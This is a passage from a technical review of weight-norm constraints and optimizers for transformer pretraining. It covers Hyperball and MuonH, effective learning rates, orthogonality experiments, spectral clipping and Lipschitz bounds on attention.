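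The choice of radius hardly mattered either. At 600 million parameters, multiplying the radius by 5 changed the perplexity, which was near 15.3, by at most about 0.03. This is because the learned scales can compensate for a change in radius. If an RMSNorm layer feeds a weight matrix, doubling the matrix and halving the layer's learned scale γ leaves their product unchanged. An and colleagues found that γ did become smaller when they increased the radius.

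The constraint therefore largely duplicates RMSNorm's learned scales, and can replace some of them in a model of this size. The evidence does not support dropping normalization altogether, because even the reduced model still rescaled its vectors in several places. Newhouse and colleagues did drop it altogether, to get a Lipschitz bound.

### Storing the weights in 16 bits

The clearest separate benefit of fixed norms is in low-precision training. Most training programs use 32-bit numbers for the weights that the optimizer updates, even when the rest of the computation uses 16 bits. An and colleagues compared this with storing the weights, gradients and optimizer state in bfloat16. The table shows how much bfloat16 storage raised the final validation loss.

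| Optimizer | 240 million parameters | 600 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.147 | 0.939 |
| MACRO, Frobenius sphere | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| MACRO, spectral sphere | 0.032 | 0.048 |

As in nGPT's baseline, rounding can erase small updates. The threshold for this is between 1/510 and 1/256 of the weight, depending on the weight's exact value. Muon's weight decay shrinks the weights by much less than that per step, so it had no effect and the weights grew. In one key matrix, the Frobenius norm reached 129 after about 2,500 steps, while each update had a norm of about 0.32. The ratio, 0.0025, is close to the rounding threshold, so rounding also erased many of the gradient updates.

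On the Frobenius sphere, the ratio of update to weight equals the learning rate η, so it cannot shrink because of growing weights. An and colleagues estimate that the fraction of the total update size that survives rounding is

1/√(1 + (τ/η)²), with τ = 1/510.

This is 98 percent at η = 0.01, 71 percent at 0.002 and 25 percent at 0.0005. The constrained runs therefore lost updates only near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

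The baseline was a version of Muon with no protection against rounding. Keeping the weights in 32 bits avoids the problem but uses more memory. Stochastic rounding reduces it by rounding up or down at random, which preserves small updates on average. An and colleagues did not test whether a fixed norm works better than stochastic rounding.

### Clipping the updates instead

A less restrictive approach limits the singular values of each update and leaves the weights free. Jiang, Semenov and Stich (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping*, applied this to AdamW and similar optimizers. Their method, SPECTRA, changes each singular value σ of the update to

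σ/√(1 + σ²/c²),

where c is usually 10. A value of 1 becomes 0.995 and a value of 100 becomes 9.95. Muon, in contrast, raises small singular values as well as lowering large ones.

For a model with 780 million parameters, clipping lowered AdamW's loss from 2.608 to 2.582 and added about 2 percent to the time per step. AdamW without clipping reached 2.590 with 20 percent more steps, and Muon reached 2.595 without the extra steps. In a smaller model trained with small batches, clipping also kept Signum, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each momentum entry, stable at a learning rate where it was otherwise unstable.

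As with Muon, weight decay then bounds the weights, but only loosely. With c = 10 and a decay strength of 0.1, the spectral norm of a square matrix can reach 100, so most of the gain probably comes from the smaller updates themselves.

One can also clip the gradients before the optimizer uses them. Jiang and colleagues found that gradient noise often has a few singular values far larger than those of the useful signal. Suppose a gradient has singular values 50, 1 and 1. Ordinary clipping scales them all by the same factor, so reducing the Frobenius norm to 2.45 leaves about 2.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Capping the singular values at 2 gives the same Frobenius norm but shrinks only the largest, leaving 2, 1 and 1.

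In *Gradient Clipping Beyond Vector Norms* (2026), this kind of clipping beat ordinary clipping on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model with three optimizers, including Muon and Adam. But in a small-batch test, Jiang and colleagues found that clipping the gradients added almost no benefit once they had clipped the updates.

### Constraining the residual connections

Fixing the norms of the weight matrices does not control what accumulates in the hidden state as each block adds its output. Xie and colleagues found that the hidden state remained the main source of outliers with SSO, and they suggested combining SSO with a constraint developed at DeepSeek.

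That constraint applies to hyper-connections, which replace the single hidden vector at each position with several parallel ones, usually four. At each layer, a small matrix B mixes these streams:

X → BX + C · block(AX),

where the rows of X are the streams, A combines them into one input for the block, and C distributes the block's output among them. An ordinary residual connection has one stream and B = 1. With free mixing matrices, small gains can compound from layer to layer.

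*mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) requires each B to be doubly stochastic, with nonnegative entries and every row and column summing to 1. Such matrices and their products have spectral norm 1. The program exponentiates the entries to make them positive, then alternately rescales the columns and rows 20 times, which makes the matrix only approximately doubly stochastic. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the largest gain across layers, measured by row and column sums, was about 1.6, compared with nearly 3,000 for unconstrained hyper-connections.

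The unconstrained model's loss also surged after about 12,000 steps, while the constrained one trained smoothly and finished with a loss 0.021 below that of an ordinary residual model. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the ordinary model scored 59.0, the unconstrained one 63.0 and the constrained one 63.4. Most of the improvement on this test came from the extra streams, and the constraint mainly kept training stable. It added 6.7 percent to training time in DeepSeek's optimized software.

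The constraint reduces flexibility. If B has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it preserves the sum of two streams but multiplies their difference by 0.8. After 60 such layers, the original difference has almost vanished. B also cannot subtract one stream from another. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) criticizes the doubly stochastic constraint for limiting what the model can express, and proposes a spectral sphere instead.

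DeepSeek has used the constraint in two released models, V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), both use constrained hyper-connections with four streams. They also apply RMSNorm to the queries and the shared key-value entries, which made QK-Clip unnecessary.

Training still produced loss spikes, which DeepSeek traced to outliers in the mixture-of-experts layers. Two further measures stopped them. The first limits the two parts that are multiplied together inside each expert, keeping one between −10 and 10 and the other at or below 10. The second uses slightly older weights to choose experts for a while after a spike, which breaks a cycle in which routing and outliers seem to reinforce each other.

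## Do fixed norms speed up training, or do they only change the effective learning rate?

Fixed norms speed up some training runs, but mostly by changing the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weights. When researchers match this ratio throughout training, runs with and without fixed norms have almost the same loss. Fixing the norms still makes the ratio easier to control, which simplifies tuning.

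### When only the direction matters

When a normalization layer directly follows a weight matrix, as QK-norm follows the query matrix, scaling the matrix doesn't change the network's output. For example, doubling the query matrix doubles every query, but the normalization layer then divides by twice as much. The loss therefore depends only on the matrix's direction (the matrix divided by its Frobenius norm), and the matrix is called scale-invariant.

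The norm still affects training because it determines how far each update turns the matrix. If the matrix, treated as one long vector, has norm 10, an update of norm 0.1 at right angles to it turns its direction by 0.57 degrees. If the matrix has norm 20, the same update turns it by only 0.29 degrees. Doubling the norm therefore slows the turning as much as halving the learning rate would.

### The equilibrium under weight decay

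As with weight normalization, updates at right angles to the weights make them longer. Weight decay counteracts this growth. If U is the Frobenius norm of the optimizer's update before multiplication by the learning rate η, and λ is the decay strength, then

new ‖W‖² = (1 − ηλ)²‖W‖² + η²U².

The growth and the shrinkage cancel out when ‖W‖ is about U√(η/(2λ)). Each update then turns the weights by about ηU/‖W‖ = √(2ηλ) radians.

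For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, Muon's update has U = 32. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the equilibrium norm is about 7.2, and each update turns the matrix by 2.6 degrees. Doubling η and halving λ doubles the norm to 14.3 but leaves the angle unchanged.

Wen, Dang and colleagues derived a version of this formula that includes momentum in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026). Momentum makes successive updates similar, which raises the norm and reduces the angle, but the angle still depends mainly on the product ηλ. They checked this with two AdamW runs, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, and the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses were nearly the same, but the query and key matrices in the layer they examined had about twice the norm in the second run.

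The equilibrium norm changes with the learning rate. If η falls to a quarter while λ stays the same, the equilibrium norm halves, so the angle per update also halves instead of falling to a quarter. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) describes a test in which the norm fell by about 60 percent from its peak with constant weight decay, but stayed nearly constant when the decay strength fell in proportion to the learning rate.

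### Hyperball

Wen and colleagues' method, Hyperball, controls the angle directly by fixing the Frobenius norms of each weight matrix and its update:

W → R · N(W − ηR · N(u)), where N(X) = X/‖X‖.

Here u is the update from any optimizer and R is the matrix's initial norm. With η = 0.01, an update perpendicular to the weights rotates them by 0.57 degrees at every stage of training. As in nGPT, the rescaling cancels almost all of the effect of weight decay. The Muon and Adam versions are called MuonH and AdamH. Both apply the constraint to the attention and MLP matrices and use ordinary Adam for the embeddings and learned scales.

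In models with 1.2 billion parameters, AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 percent more tokens to match MuonH's loss, and about 10 percent more to match Muon with weight decay. Muon with weight decay would therefore have needed roughly 9 to 18 percent more tokens to match MuonH. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with MuonH on 159 billion tokens finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's. However, the researchers chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, and did not include Muon with weight decay in the comparison.

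The advantage is much smaller against a well-tuned Muon. Wen and colleagues also report results from a public benchmark in which contributors try to train a small GPT model to a loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. AdamH needed 4,875 steps and AdamW needed 5,625, but MuonH and tuned Muon with weight decay both needed 3,325.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) compares MuonH with Muon on a 208-million-parameter model, after jointly tuning Muon's learning rate and weight decay. MuonH reached a loss of 2.475 and Muon 2.479. A poor choice of weight decay raised Muon's loss to 2.500, which could make MuonH's advantage look about six times as large. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of weight decay that weakens as the learning rate falls. Most of the apparent gain came from poorly tuned baselines, although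 a small real advantage remained and grew with model size.

### Matching the effective learning rate

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the norm of the weights matters apart from its influence on the effective learning rate. They did a reference run, then repeated it with very different learning rate schedules, including one that rose steadily and one that oscillated. After each step, they rescaled the weight matrices so that the ratio of learning rate to norm matched the reference run. For example, if the reference run had a learning rate of 0.001 and a norm of 10, the weights in a run with a learning rate of 0.002 would be rescaled to a norm of 20.

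The loss curves almost coincided. The difference in loss, averaged over each run after warmup, had a median of 0.0025 across 26 comparisons and never exceeded 0.005. The models had 100 million to 1 billion parameters and included dense transformers, mixtures of experts and a design with mostly linear attention. The match held for AdamW, Muon and Signum, and on three text collections.

This result does not follow from scale invariance, because most of a transformer is not exactly scale-invariant. Enlarging an MLP's last matrix makes the block's output larger relative to the unchanged input that the residual connection adds to it. Enlarging the matrix that produces the logits makes the model's predictions more confident.

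The match also depends on the architecture and on how quickly the norm changes. The table shows the average loss differences for a 124-million-parameter model trained with AdamW. For scale, the last two rows give the differences between ordinary runs with different random seeds. The matched runs shared the same seeds.

| Comparison | Average loss difference |
|---|---|
| Matched ratio, standard model | 0.0023 |
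| Matched ratio, no QK-norm | 0.0052 |
| Matched ratio, no QK-norm and fixed RMSNorm scales | 0.0184 |
| Matched ratio, learning rate and norm oscillate together 2 times | 0.0028 |
| Matched ratio, learning rate and norm oscillate together 32 times | 0.0075 |
| Different initial weights | 0.0111 |
| Different order of training data | 0.0162 |

Fixing the RMSNorm scales makes the model closer to scale-invariant, so its effect is surprising. A possible explanation is that learned scales adjust to compensate for changes in the norm, but take time to do so. This delay would also explain why fast oscillations weaken the match. Liu and colleagues suggest a mechanism like this but have not established one.

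They then tested weight decay and Hyperball by changing only the learning rate of a comparison run. A run without weight decay followed one with weight decay to within 0.0048. Muon with weight decay followed MuonH to within 0.0012 from step 7,500 onward, after a larger difference at the start. In the reverse test, MuonH followed Muon to within 0.0025.

The loss was also easier to predict from the effective learning rate than from the ordinary one. Liu and colleagues used four runs without Hyperball to fit a formula that predicts the loss from the learning rate schedule. On two new runs with Hyperball, the formula's typical error was 0.25 with the ordinary learning rate and 0.02 with the effective one.

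Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, independently found that giving Muon the same effective learning rate as MuonH largely reproduces MuonH's loss curve, and vice versa. They also tested whether Hyperball's benefit comes from removing the part of each update that points along the weights. That part had little direct effect on how far a step turned the weights, so removing it could not explain the difference between the two optimizers.

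### Why the benefit appears late

Runs with weight decay or fixed norms often have a higher loss than runs without them early in training, and reach a lower loss only near the end. Their larger effective steps make faster progress but add noise, because each step uses only a small sample of the training data. This noise hides the progress until the effective learning rate falls.

In an extreme example, Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) applied weight decay to a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the first 44 percent of training (*Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*). When they turned it off, the loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without decay, but by the end of training it was 0.028 lower. The weight norms were 12 to 16 percent of the other run's when the decay stopped, and 60 to 66 percent at the end.

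To test whether the larger relative steps caused the improvement, they recorded the relative step sizes in runs of a 162-million-parameter model with and without early weight decay, then replayed them in new runs with fixed norms. The step sizes from the run with early decay gave a loss 0.022 lower than those from the other run, compared with a gap of 0.017 between the original runs. Most of the difference came from steps after the decay had ended. This is good evidence that the step sizes are enough to produce the gain, although the replay averaged them over several types of matrix and used a modified optimizer.

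### The effect of the schedule

The learning rate schedule can determine whether fixed norms or weight decay gives the lower loss. *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled* (Yu, Ma et al., 2026) compared the two under cosine decay, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, and under a schedule with a long constant phase before the final decay.

With cosine decay, the fixed-norm run started behind but finished ahead. The weights in the other run grew early on, which reduced its effective learning rate too soon and slowed its later progress. But growing weights help during a long constant phase because they lower the effective learning rate when the schedule does not. With fixed norms, the effective learning rate stayed at its peak, and the final decay was not enough for the run to catch up. Matching the effective learning rates again made the loss curves nearly coincide.

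Yu and colleagues used this result to design AIR, a better learning-rate schedule for fixed norms. It follows the curve 1/√(1 + k/α), where k is the number of steps since warmup and α is usually an eighth of the decay period. They shift and stretch the curve to match the desired initial and final learning rates. The table shows the results for two mixture-of-experts models trained with Muon.

| Model (active / total parameters) | Method | Training loss | Evaluation loss | Average benchmark score |
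|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million / 4.7 billion | Weight decay, cosine | 1.753 | 2.205 | 28.0 |
| | Fixed norms, cosine | 1.740 | 2.185 | 29.2 |
| | Fixed norms, AIR | 1.730 | 2.174 | 30.0 |
| 790 million / 35.7 billion | Weight decay, cosine | 1.423 | 1.857 | 53.7 |
| | Fixed norms, cosine | 1.431 | 1.843 | 56.2 |
| | Fixed norms, AIR | 1.421 | 1.832 | 57.8 |

Changing the schedule lowered the training loss by about 0.01 for both models, about as much as switching from weight decay to fixed norms did for the smaller model. The gain also appeared in a run with weight decay that followed AIR's effective learning rate, so it does not require fixed norms.

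The larger model's results are harder to explain because, with cosine decay, fixed norms gave a worse training loss than weight decay but a better evaluation loss and higher benchmark scores. Fixed norms may have a benefit that training loss does not capture. But this is only one pair of runs, and Yu and colleagues tuned the peak learning rate on a fixed-norm model, which may have put weight decay at a disadvantage.

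A faster decay is not always better. Xiao and colleagues found a schedule that brought MuonH to the benchmark's target loss in 3,150 steps instead of 3,175. But with some schedules, MuonH progressed faster early on and later fell behind ordinary Muon.

### Letting the norm grow slowly

Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, argue that the norm does not need to be fixed, as long as it grows slowly. Their optimizer subtracts the part of Muon's update O that points along the weights:

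O → O − (⟨W, O⟩/‖W‖²)W,

where ⟨W, O⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The remaining update is at right angles to the weights, so they lengthen only slightly. Suppose the weights start with norm 1 and each step has norm 0.01. If every step pointed straight outward, the norm would reach 101 after 10,000 steps. With MuonGS it would reach at most 1.41. In the long run, the norm grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps.

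Glentis and colleagues add up the effective learning rates over all steps to measure how much the weights can still move. In a 160-million-parameter model, raising ordinary Muon's learning rate 16-fold increased this sum only from 0.165 to 0.190, because the weights grew by almost the same factor. The best runs with weight decay had sums of 0.3 to 0.4 and a perplexity of about 22.0, compared with 22.5 for the best run without it.

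In long runs with models of 160 and 400 million parameters, MuonH would have needed up to about 15 percent more tokens to match MuonGS. Glentis and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method but used the same schedule shape for both. In MuonGS, the growing norm lowers the effective learning rate more than the schedule alone does. At a constant learning rate, norm growth at the maximum rate would make the effective learning rate fall roughly as 1/√t, the same shape as AIR. A better schedule might therefore close the gap for MuonH, but Glentis and colleagues did not test this by matching the effective learning rates.

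### Tuning and transfer

If runs with and without fixed norms can follow the same loss curve, the remaining argument for fixed norms is convenience. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the run without weight decay needed a learning rate of about 0.04, more than 20 times the usual peak for that model, to match the loss curve. With fixed norms, the schedule sets the relative step size directly and there is no weight decay to tune.

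This control should also help a learning rate tuned on a small model work on a larger one. Wen and colleagues varied the depth from 4 to 512 layers and, separately, the width from 128 to 2,048. With Hyperball, the best learning rate changed by at most a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 to 4 for AdamW and Muon with weight decay. A factor of 1.4 was one step on their search grid, so the true change may have been smaller or somewhat larger. Xie and colleagues saw similar stability with SSO, which fixes spectral norms instead.

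*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* disputes the result for depth. In its experiments, MuonH's best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as models grew from 8 to 24 layers and widened in proportion. The paper's explanation is that Hyperball gives every layer the same relative step, so the combined change grows with the number of layers. Even if the model divides each block's output by the square root of the depth, the combined change still grows with that square root. Dividing the learning rate by the same factor kept the best base learning rate between 0.014 and 0.016. Wen and colleagues arranged the normalization layers differently and kept the width fixed, which may explain part of the disagreement.

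The best learning rate also fell as training got longer. It was proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.32, which is almost the same as νGPT's rule.

The depth and token corrections had a large effect on bigger models. The researchers tuned each method only on the smallest model and then scaled it up to 3.8 billion parameters. At that size, ordinary Muon with its own scaling rules would have needed 1.58 times as much computation to match MuonH with the corrections, but only 0.70 times as much to match MuonH without them. Since the smallest models performed about equally well, much of the gain at large scale probably came from choosing a better learning rate. A separately tuned Muon might have closed some of the gap.

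Fixed norms also work in longer training runs. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) used MuonH to train *Puro-2B*, a model with about 2 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens for less than $6,900 in computing costs.

The evidence that fixed norms make tuning easier is stronger than the evidence that they lower the final loss. The best-controlled comparison with Muon found a gain of only 0.004, and matching the effective learning rate removes most of the difference in training loss. The matching experiments provide little evidence about performance on other tasks. They also don't establish which norm to fix, and fixing the length of each row has outperformed MuonH in some tests.

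## Do orthogonal weights help language models?

Orthogonal weights did not reliably improve language models in the largest controlled test so far, in which Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 3.1 billion parameters. Keeping the direction of each weight matrix row on a sphere and learning its length separately lowered the loss slightly, but also making the rows perpendicular gave no consistent further gain. The team also re-examined five earlier reports of benefits from orthogonality and traced the gains to other causes, though the evidence is stronger for some methods than for others.

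### Evidence from recurrent networks

The case for orthogonality is strongest in recurrent networks, where any stretching or shrinking compounds at every time step. Even there, exact orthogonality can hurt. In *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017) wrote the recurrent matrix as USVᵀ, kept U and V orthogonal, and let the singular values range from 1 − m to 1 + m. When the task was to recognize handwritten digits from pixels that arrive one at a time, accuracy was 77.2 percent with exact orthogonality (m = 0), 94.1 percent with m = 0.1, and 93.2 percent with no limit on the singular values.

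All three networks started with an orthogonal matrix. A network with a standard random start and no limit reached only 66.7 percent, so the orthogonal start helped more than the constraint during training. The exactly orthogonal network did worse than the best one largely because the tanh activation shrinks signals. Singular values that were free to change drifted up to about 1.05 on average, which offsets the shrinkage. When Vorontsov and colleagues multiplied the input to the tanh by 1.05, the exactly orthogonal network nearly matched the best accuracy.

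Results on text depended on sentence length. The network predicted the next character in sentences of up to 75 characters with a score of 2.16 bits per character under exact orthogonality and 2.06 without a limit (lower is better). With sentences of up to 300 characters, exact orthogonality was better, scoring 2.20 compared with 2.34. Tight limits also helped the network learn to remember symbols for 10,000 steps, a task it failed to learn with no limit.

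Transformers need this help less because attention reaches earlier positions directly, and residual connections and normalization layers already keep signals at a workable size.

### Different constraints for attention and MLP blocks

In *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, Yoshihara (2026) tested whether attention and MLP blocks need different constraints by training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on about 3.3 billion tokens with manifold Muon. Besides the Stiefel constraint, Yoshihara tried a weaker one, DGram, which makes the columns of a matrix perpendicular but lets them have any length.

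| Attention | MLP | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.386 |
| Stiefel | Stiefel | 3.368 |
| Stiefel | DGram | 3.354 |
| DGram | Stiefel | unstable |
| DGram | DGram | unstable |

Yoshihara's explanation starts with the attention logits. If the input vectors have length R and each query has d_k entries, no logit can exceed

R² · ‖W_Q‖ · ‖W_K‖ / √d_k,

where ‖W_Q‖ and ‖W_K‖ are the spectral norms of the query and key matrices. In this model, inputs with RMS norm 1 have R² = 768, and d_k is 64. The Stiefel constraint therefore limits every logit to 96. DGram sets no limit, and in both unstable runs the largest singular value in the attention matrices exploded. Exploding logits would then leave the softmax with almost no gradient.

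An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each entry separately, so one large entry does not suppress the others. Normalization layers can also offset some of the change in scale. In the best run, the MLP matrices' singular values grew too, but training stayed stable.

Yoshihara did not measure the logits, so part of this explanation remains untested. Weight decay might also have prevented the growth, but the DGram matrices had none. Every run used the same learning rate and random seed, so the gap of 0.014 between the two best runs could be due to chance or tuning.

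### Making blocks of rows perpendicular

Hu and colleagues used larger models and varied the amount of orthogonality gradually. They split each matrix into blocks of d neighboring rows and made the rows within each block perpendicular, with a learned length for every row. With d = 1, no rows have to be perpendicular, and the constraint is a row sphere with learned lengths. Raising d makes more rows perpendicular and changes nothing else about the constraint. In a matrix with 1,024 rows, d = 32 makes about 3 percent of row pairs perpendicular.

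The table gives validation losses averaged over three random seeds. The constrained runs used OrthMuon. MuonH is the version of Muon that fixes each matrix's Frobenius norm.

| Method | 360 million parameters, 14 billion tokens | 360 million, 55 billion tokens | 1.3 billion, 51 billion tokens | 3.1 billion, 125 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.475 | 2.372 | 2.197 | 2.036 |
| MuonH | 2.469 | 2.362 | 2.191 | 2.031 |
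| Row sphere (d = 1) | 2.462 | 2.356 | 2.184 | 2.024 |
| d = 8 | 2.463 | 2.358 | – | – |
| d = 32 | 2.467 | 2.360 | 2.186 | 2.025 |

With d = 8, the loss was about the same as on the row sphere. With d = 32, it was higher for every seed of the smallest model, and matching the row sphere would have taken about 5 to 6 percent more training steps. This gap shrank in larger models, and at 3.1 billion parameters it was within the noise.

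Larger blocks raised the loss much more. The next table shows how much higher each loss was than the row sphere's in the shortest training runs, in thousandths of a nat (the unit of the loss).

| Block size d | OrthMuon, 360 million | Manifold Muon, 360 million | OrthMuon, 1.3 billion | Manifold Muon, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5.2 | 35.5 | 1.9 | 27.6 |
| 128 | 19.3 | – | 8.2 | – |
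| 256 | 37.2 | 44.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 |
| 1,024 | 155.1 | 142.0 | 56.9 | 62.6 |

Manifold Muon computes the steepest step that the constraint allows, so OrthMuon's cheaper approximation does not explain the poor results.

One possible cause is that perpendicular rows leave the matrix too little freedom. To test this, Hu and colleagues replaced the row lengths in each block with a symmetric positive definite matrix S, making the block SQ, where Q has orthonormal rows. SQ can represent any block with linearly independent rows, so the block no longer needs its rows to be perpendicular. With d = 32, this removed the penalty but did not reliably improve on the row sphere. With very large blocks, much of the penalty remained.

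Enforcing orthogonality may improve little. In the 360-million-parameter row-sphere model, the average absolute cosine between rows in the same group of 32 was 0.030, close to the 0.025 expected for random vectors with 1,024 entries, so the rows were already almost perpendicular. Making them exactly perpendicular evened out the singular values of each block but raised the loss.

### A small gain in queries and keys

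The SQ form did help in one case, when Hu and colleagues applied it only to the query and key matrices, in blocks of 64 rows. The smallest model's loss was 4.6 thousandths lower than with a row sphere whose row lengths had a better-tuned learning rate. The gain shrank to 3.3 thousandths with twice as much training. It was 1.1 thousandths at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.7 thousandths at 3.1 billion, both within the noise.

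This gain is only weak evidence that orthogonality helps, because S can mix the rows, so they may no longer be perpendicular. The size of S is also unbounded. In the largest model, using blocks of 128 rows raised the loss slightly, and a few attention heads had logits between 300 and 5,000.

### What the row sphere contributes

The row sphere beat tuned Muon by 0.012 to 0.018 at every model size and training length. In the smallest model, about half of this gain came from fixing the row lengths during training and the rest from the learned lengths. In the shorter runs, MuonH did about as well as a row sphere without learned lengths, and in the longest it did slightly better.

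The optimizer also matters. Weight normalization can represent the same matrices as the row sphere, but with Muon it produced only 5.5 thousandths of the 13.1-thousandth gain in the shortest run. As with MuonH, part of the row sphere's advantage over Muon may come from a different effective learning rate. The comparison between block sizes avoids this problem because every version has the same row lengths in Q and the same learning rate.

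### Other tests and limits

Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 130-million-parameter diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. With Muon, the row sphere lowered the FID from 21.55 to 20.81, while making blocks of 64 query and key rows perpendicular gave 21.06. Without QK-norm, some AdamW and row-sphere runs diverged late in training, but runs with perpendicular blocks and one shared length per block did not. This constraint limits the size of the query and key matrices. QK-norm prevented the divergence in every run and gave better images, so orthogonality was not necessary for stability.

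After fine-tuning on commonsense questions with the same AdamW recipe, the 3.1-billion-parameter models with perpendicular blocks scored within 0.4 points of their row-sphere counterparts, but the test could not detect differences smaller than about 2 to 6 points.

All these experiments come from one group, and none of the language models had more than 3.1 billion parameters. The blocks always contained neighboring rows, so a different grouping might give better results. Hu and colleagues also did not test soft penalties, which is an important gap because nearly orthogonal matrices often work better than exactly orthogonal ones in recurrent networks.

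### POET and Pion

*Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) introduced POET, which keeps a random matrix W₀ fixed and trains two orthogonal matrices R and P, so the weight matrix is RW₀P. This matrix always has the same singular values as W₀, but its rows need not be perpendicular. Qiu and colleagues reported a perplexity of 13.70 for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.73 for AdamW, a difference of about 0.07 in loss.

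Hu and colleagues found that the released code stores the AdamW baseline's weights in bfloat16, as the original nGPT comparison did. In a 130-million-parameter model trained on 0.2 billion tokens, switching to 32-bit storage lowered AdamW's loss by 0.149 and POET's by 0.127, which reduced POET's lead from 0.031 to 0.009.

In a separate implementation that applied POET only to attention, POET led AdamW by 0.370 after 0.6 billion training tokens but trailed it by 0.019 after 30 billion. These tests used one seed each and did not repeat the full 1.3-billion-parameter run. They make the original gain doubtful but do not show how much of it would remain with a better baseline.

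Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pion*, turned the idea into an optimizer that rotates the weight matrix from both sides:

W → exp(−ηA) W exp(−ηB),

where A and B are skew-symmetric matrices computed from the gradient. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, Pion's loss was 2.735, compared with 2.770 for AdamW and 2.723 for Muon. Pion still had a higher average score than Muon on eight language tasks, 47.7 compared with 46.3.

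In Hu and colleagues' rerun, Pion's loss was 0.015 higher than AdamW's with bfloat16 storage and 0.095 higher with 32-bit storage. Storage precision matters, but it can't explain why Pion did worse than even the weaker bfloat16 baseline. The rerun used texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 256 and only one seed, so the change in setup may have contributed to the result.

Hu and colleagues did not retest Pion's stability, which Shi and colleagues had tested by removing every normalization layer from a 60-million-parameter model. AdamW and Muon soon failed with numerical overflow, while Pion completed the run. Both Pion and *POET-X* (2026), a more memory-efficient version of POET, appeared before Hu and colleagues' study, so neither paper contains a reply to it.

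### Module-wise constraints and fine-tuning methods

To re-examine Yoshihara's result, Hu and colleagues started with a 360-million-parameter model that used the row sphere everywhere and changed one type of block at a time. Using DGram in the MLP blocks raised the loss by 0.0126, and using perpendicular groups of 32 rows in the attention blocks raised it by 0.0032.

The optimizer accounted for much of DGram's poor result. Projecting the weights back onto the constraint set gave a loss of 2.481 when every matrix used DGram. Training perpendicular unit rows and their lengths separately gave 2.467, although both methods aim for the same kind of matrix. Yoshihara constrained whole matrices in a different model, so this was not a replication. The original improvement might be real or might reflect an untuned baseline.

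The evidence is clearer for StelLA, a version of LoRA that writes the low-rank update as USVᵀ and makes the columns of U and V orthonormal. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-3-8B with four seeds and measured average accuracy on eight commonsense tasks:

| Constraint on U and V | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.5 |
| Strong weight decay | 86.4 |
| Columns of length 1 | 86.7 |
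| Orthonormal columns | 86.6 |

Controlling the column lengths gave the whole gain, and weight decay alone gave most of it.

PSOFT instead applies a nearly orthogonal transformation within a small subspace of the pretrained weights. Hu and colleagues tried replacing this transformation with other matrices, choosing each method's learning rate by validation loss. PSOFT scored 80.5 percent accuracy, a matrix whose rows have length 1 scored 81.1, and an unconstrained matrix scored 81.0. But at a lower learning rate, PSOFT scored 81.3 percent and the unit-row version 81.1. Orthogonality was therefore unnecessary for good accuracy in this test, but there is no clear evidence that it reduced accuracy.

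## Can a transformer have a Lipschitz bound at all?

A transformer can have a Lipschitz bound, but its standard parts make the bound either infinite or far too large to use. Researchers have found replacements for these parts. If every block in the modified network has a bound of 1, the whole network does too, at any depth. This requires keeping the weights and activations within small limits, and the bound rises extremely fast when they exceed those limits.

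### Why attention has no global bound

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no Lipschitz constant. An example with one number per token shows why. Suppose the query, key and value weights all equal 1, an earlier token has input t, and the current token has input x. The attention scores are xt for the earlier token and x² for the current one, and the output is the softmax-weighted average of t and x.

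At x = 0 both scores are 0, so the output is t/2. If t = 10, increasing x to 0.1 raises the earlier token's weight from 50 to 73 percent, and the output goes from 5 to 7.3. If t = 100, increasing x to 0.01 changes the weight by the same amount, and the output goes from 50 to 73. The exact slope at x = 0 is 1/2 + t²/4, which is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100.

With more tokens, the slope at x = 0 grows with the variance of the inputs, which has no upper limit. Adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't help.

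The t² in the slope comes from the multiplications around the softmax. The score contains x times t, and the resulting weight multiplies t again. The softmax itself is not the cause. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proved that its Lipschitz constant is only 1/2, where earlier work had usually assumed 1.

Attention has a Lipschitz bound if its inputs are limited in size. The review by Luo and colleagues lists several such bounds, which grow with the size of the inputs and the length of the text.

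### Normalization and residual connections

Layer normalization limits the size of attention's inputs, but its slope is very steep when a vector's entries are nearly equal. Most implementations add a small number ε to the variance of the entries to avoid dividing by zero. The formulas in *Measure Neural Mappings* (2026) show that the steepest slope is then 1/√ε, or about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵.

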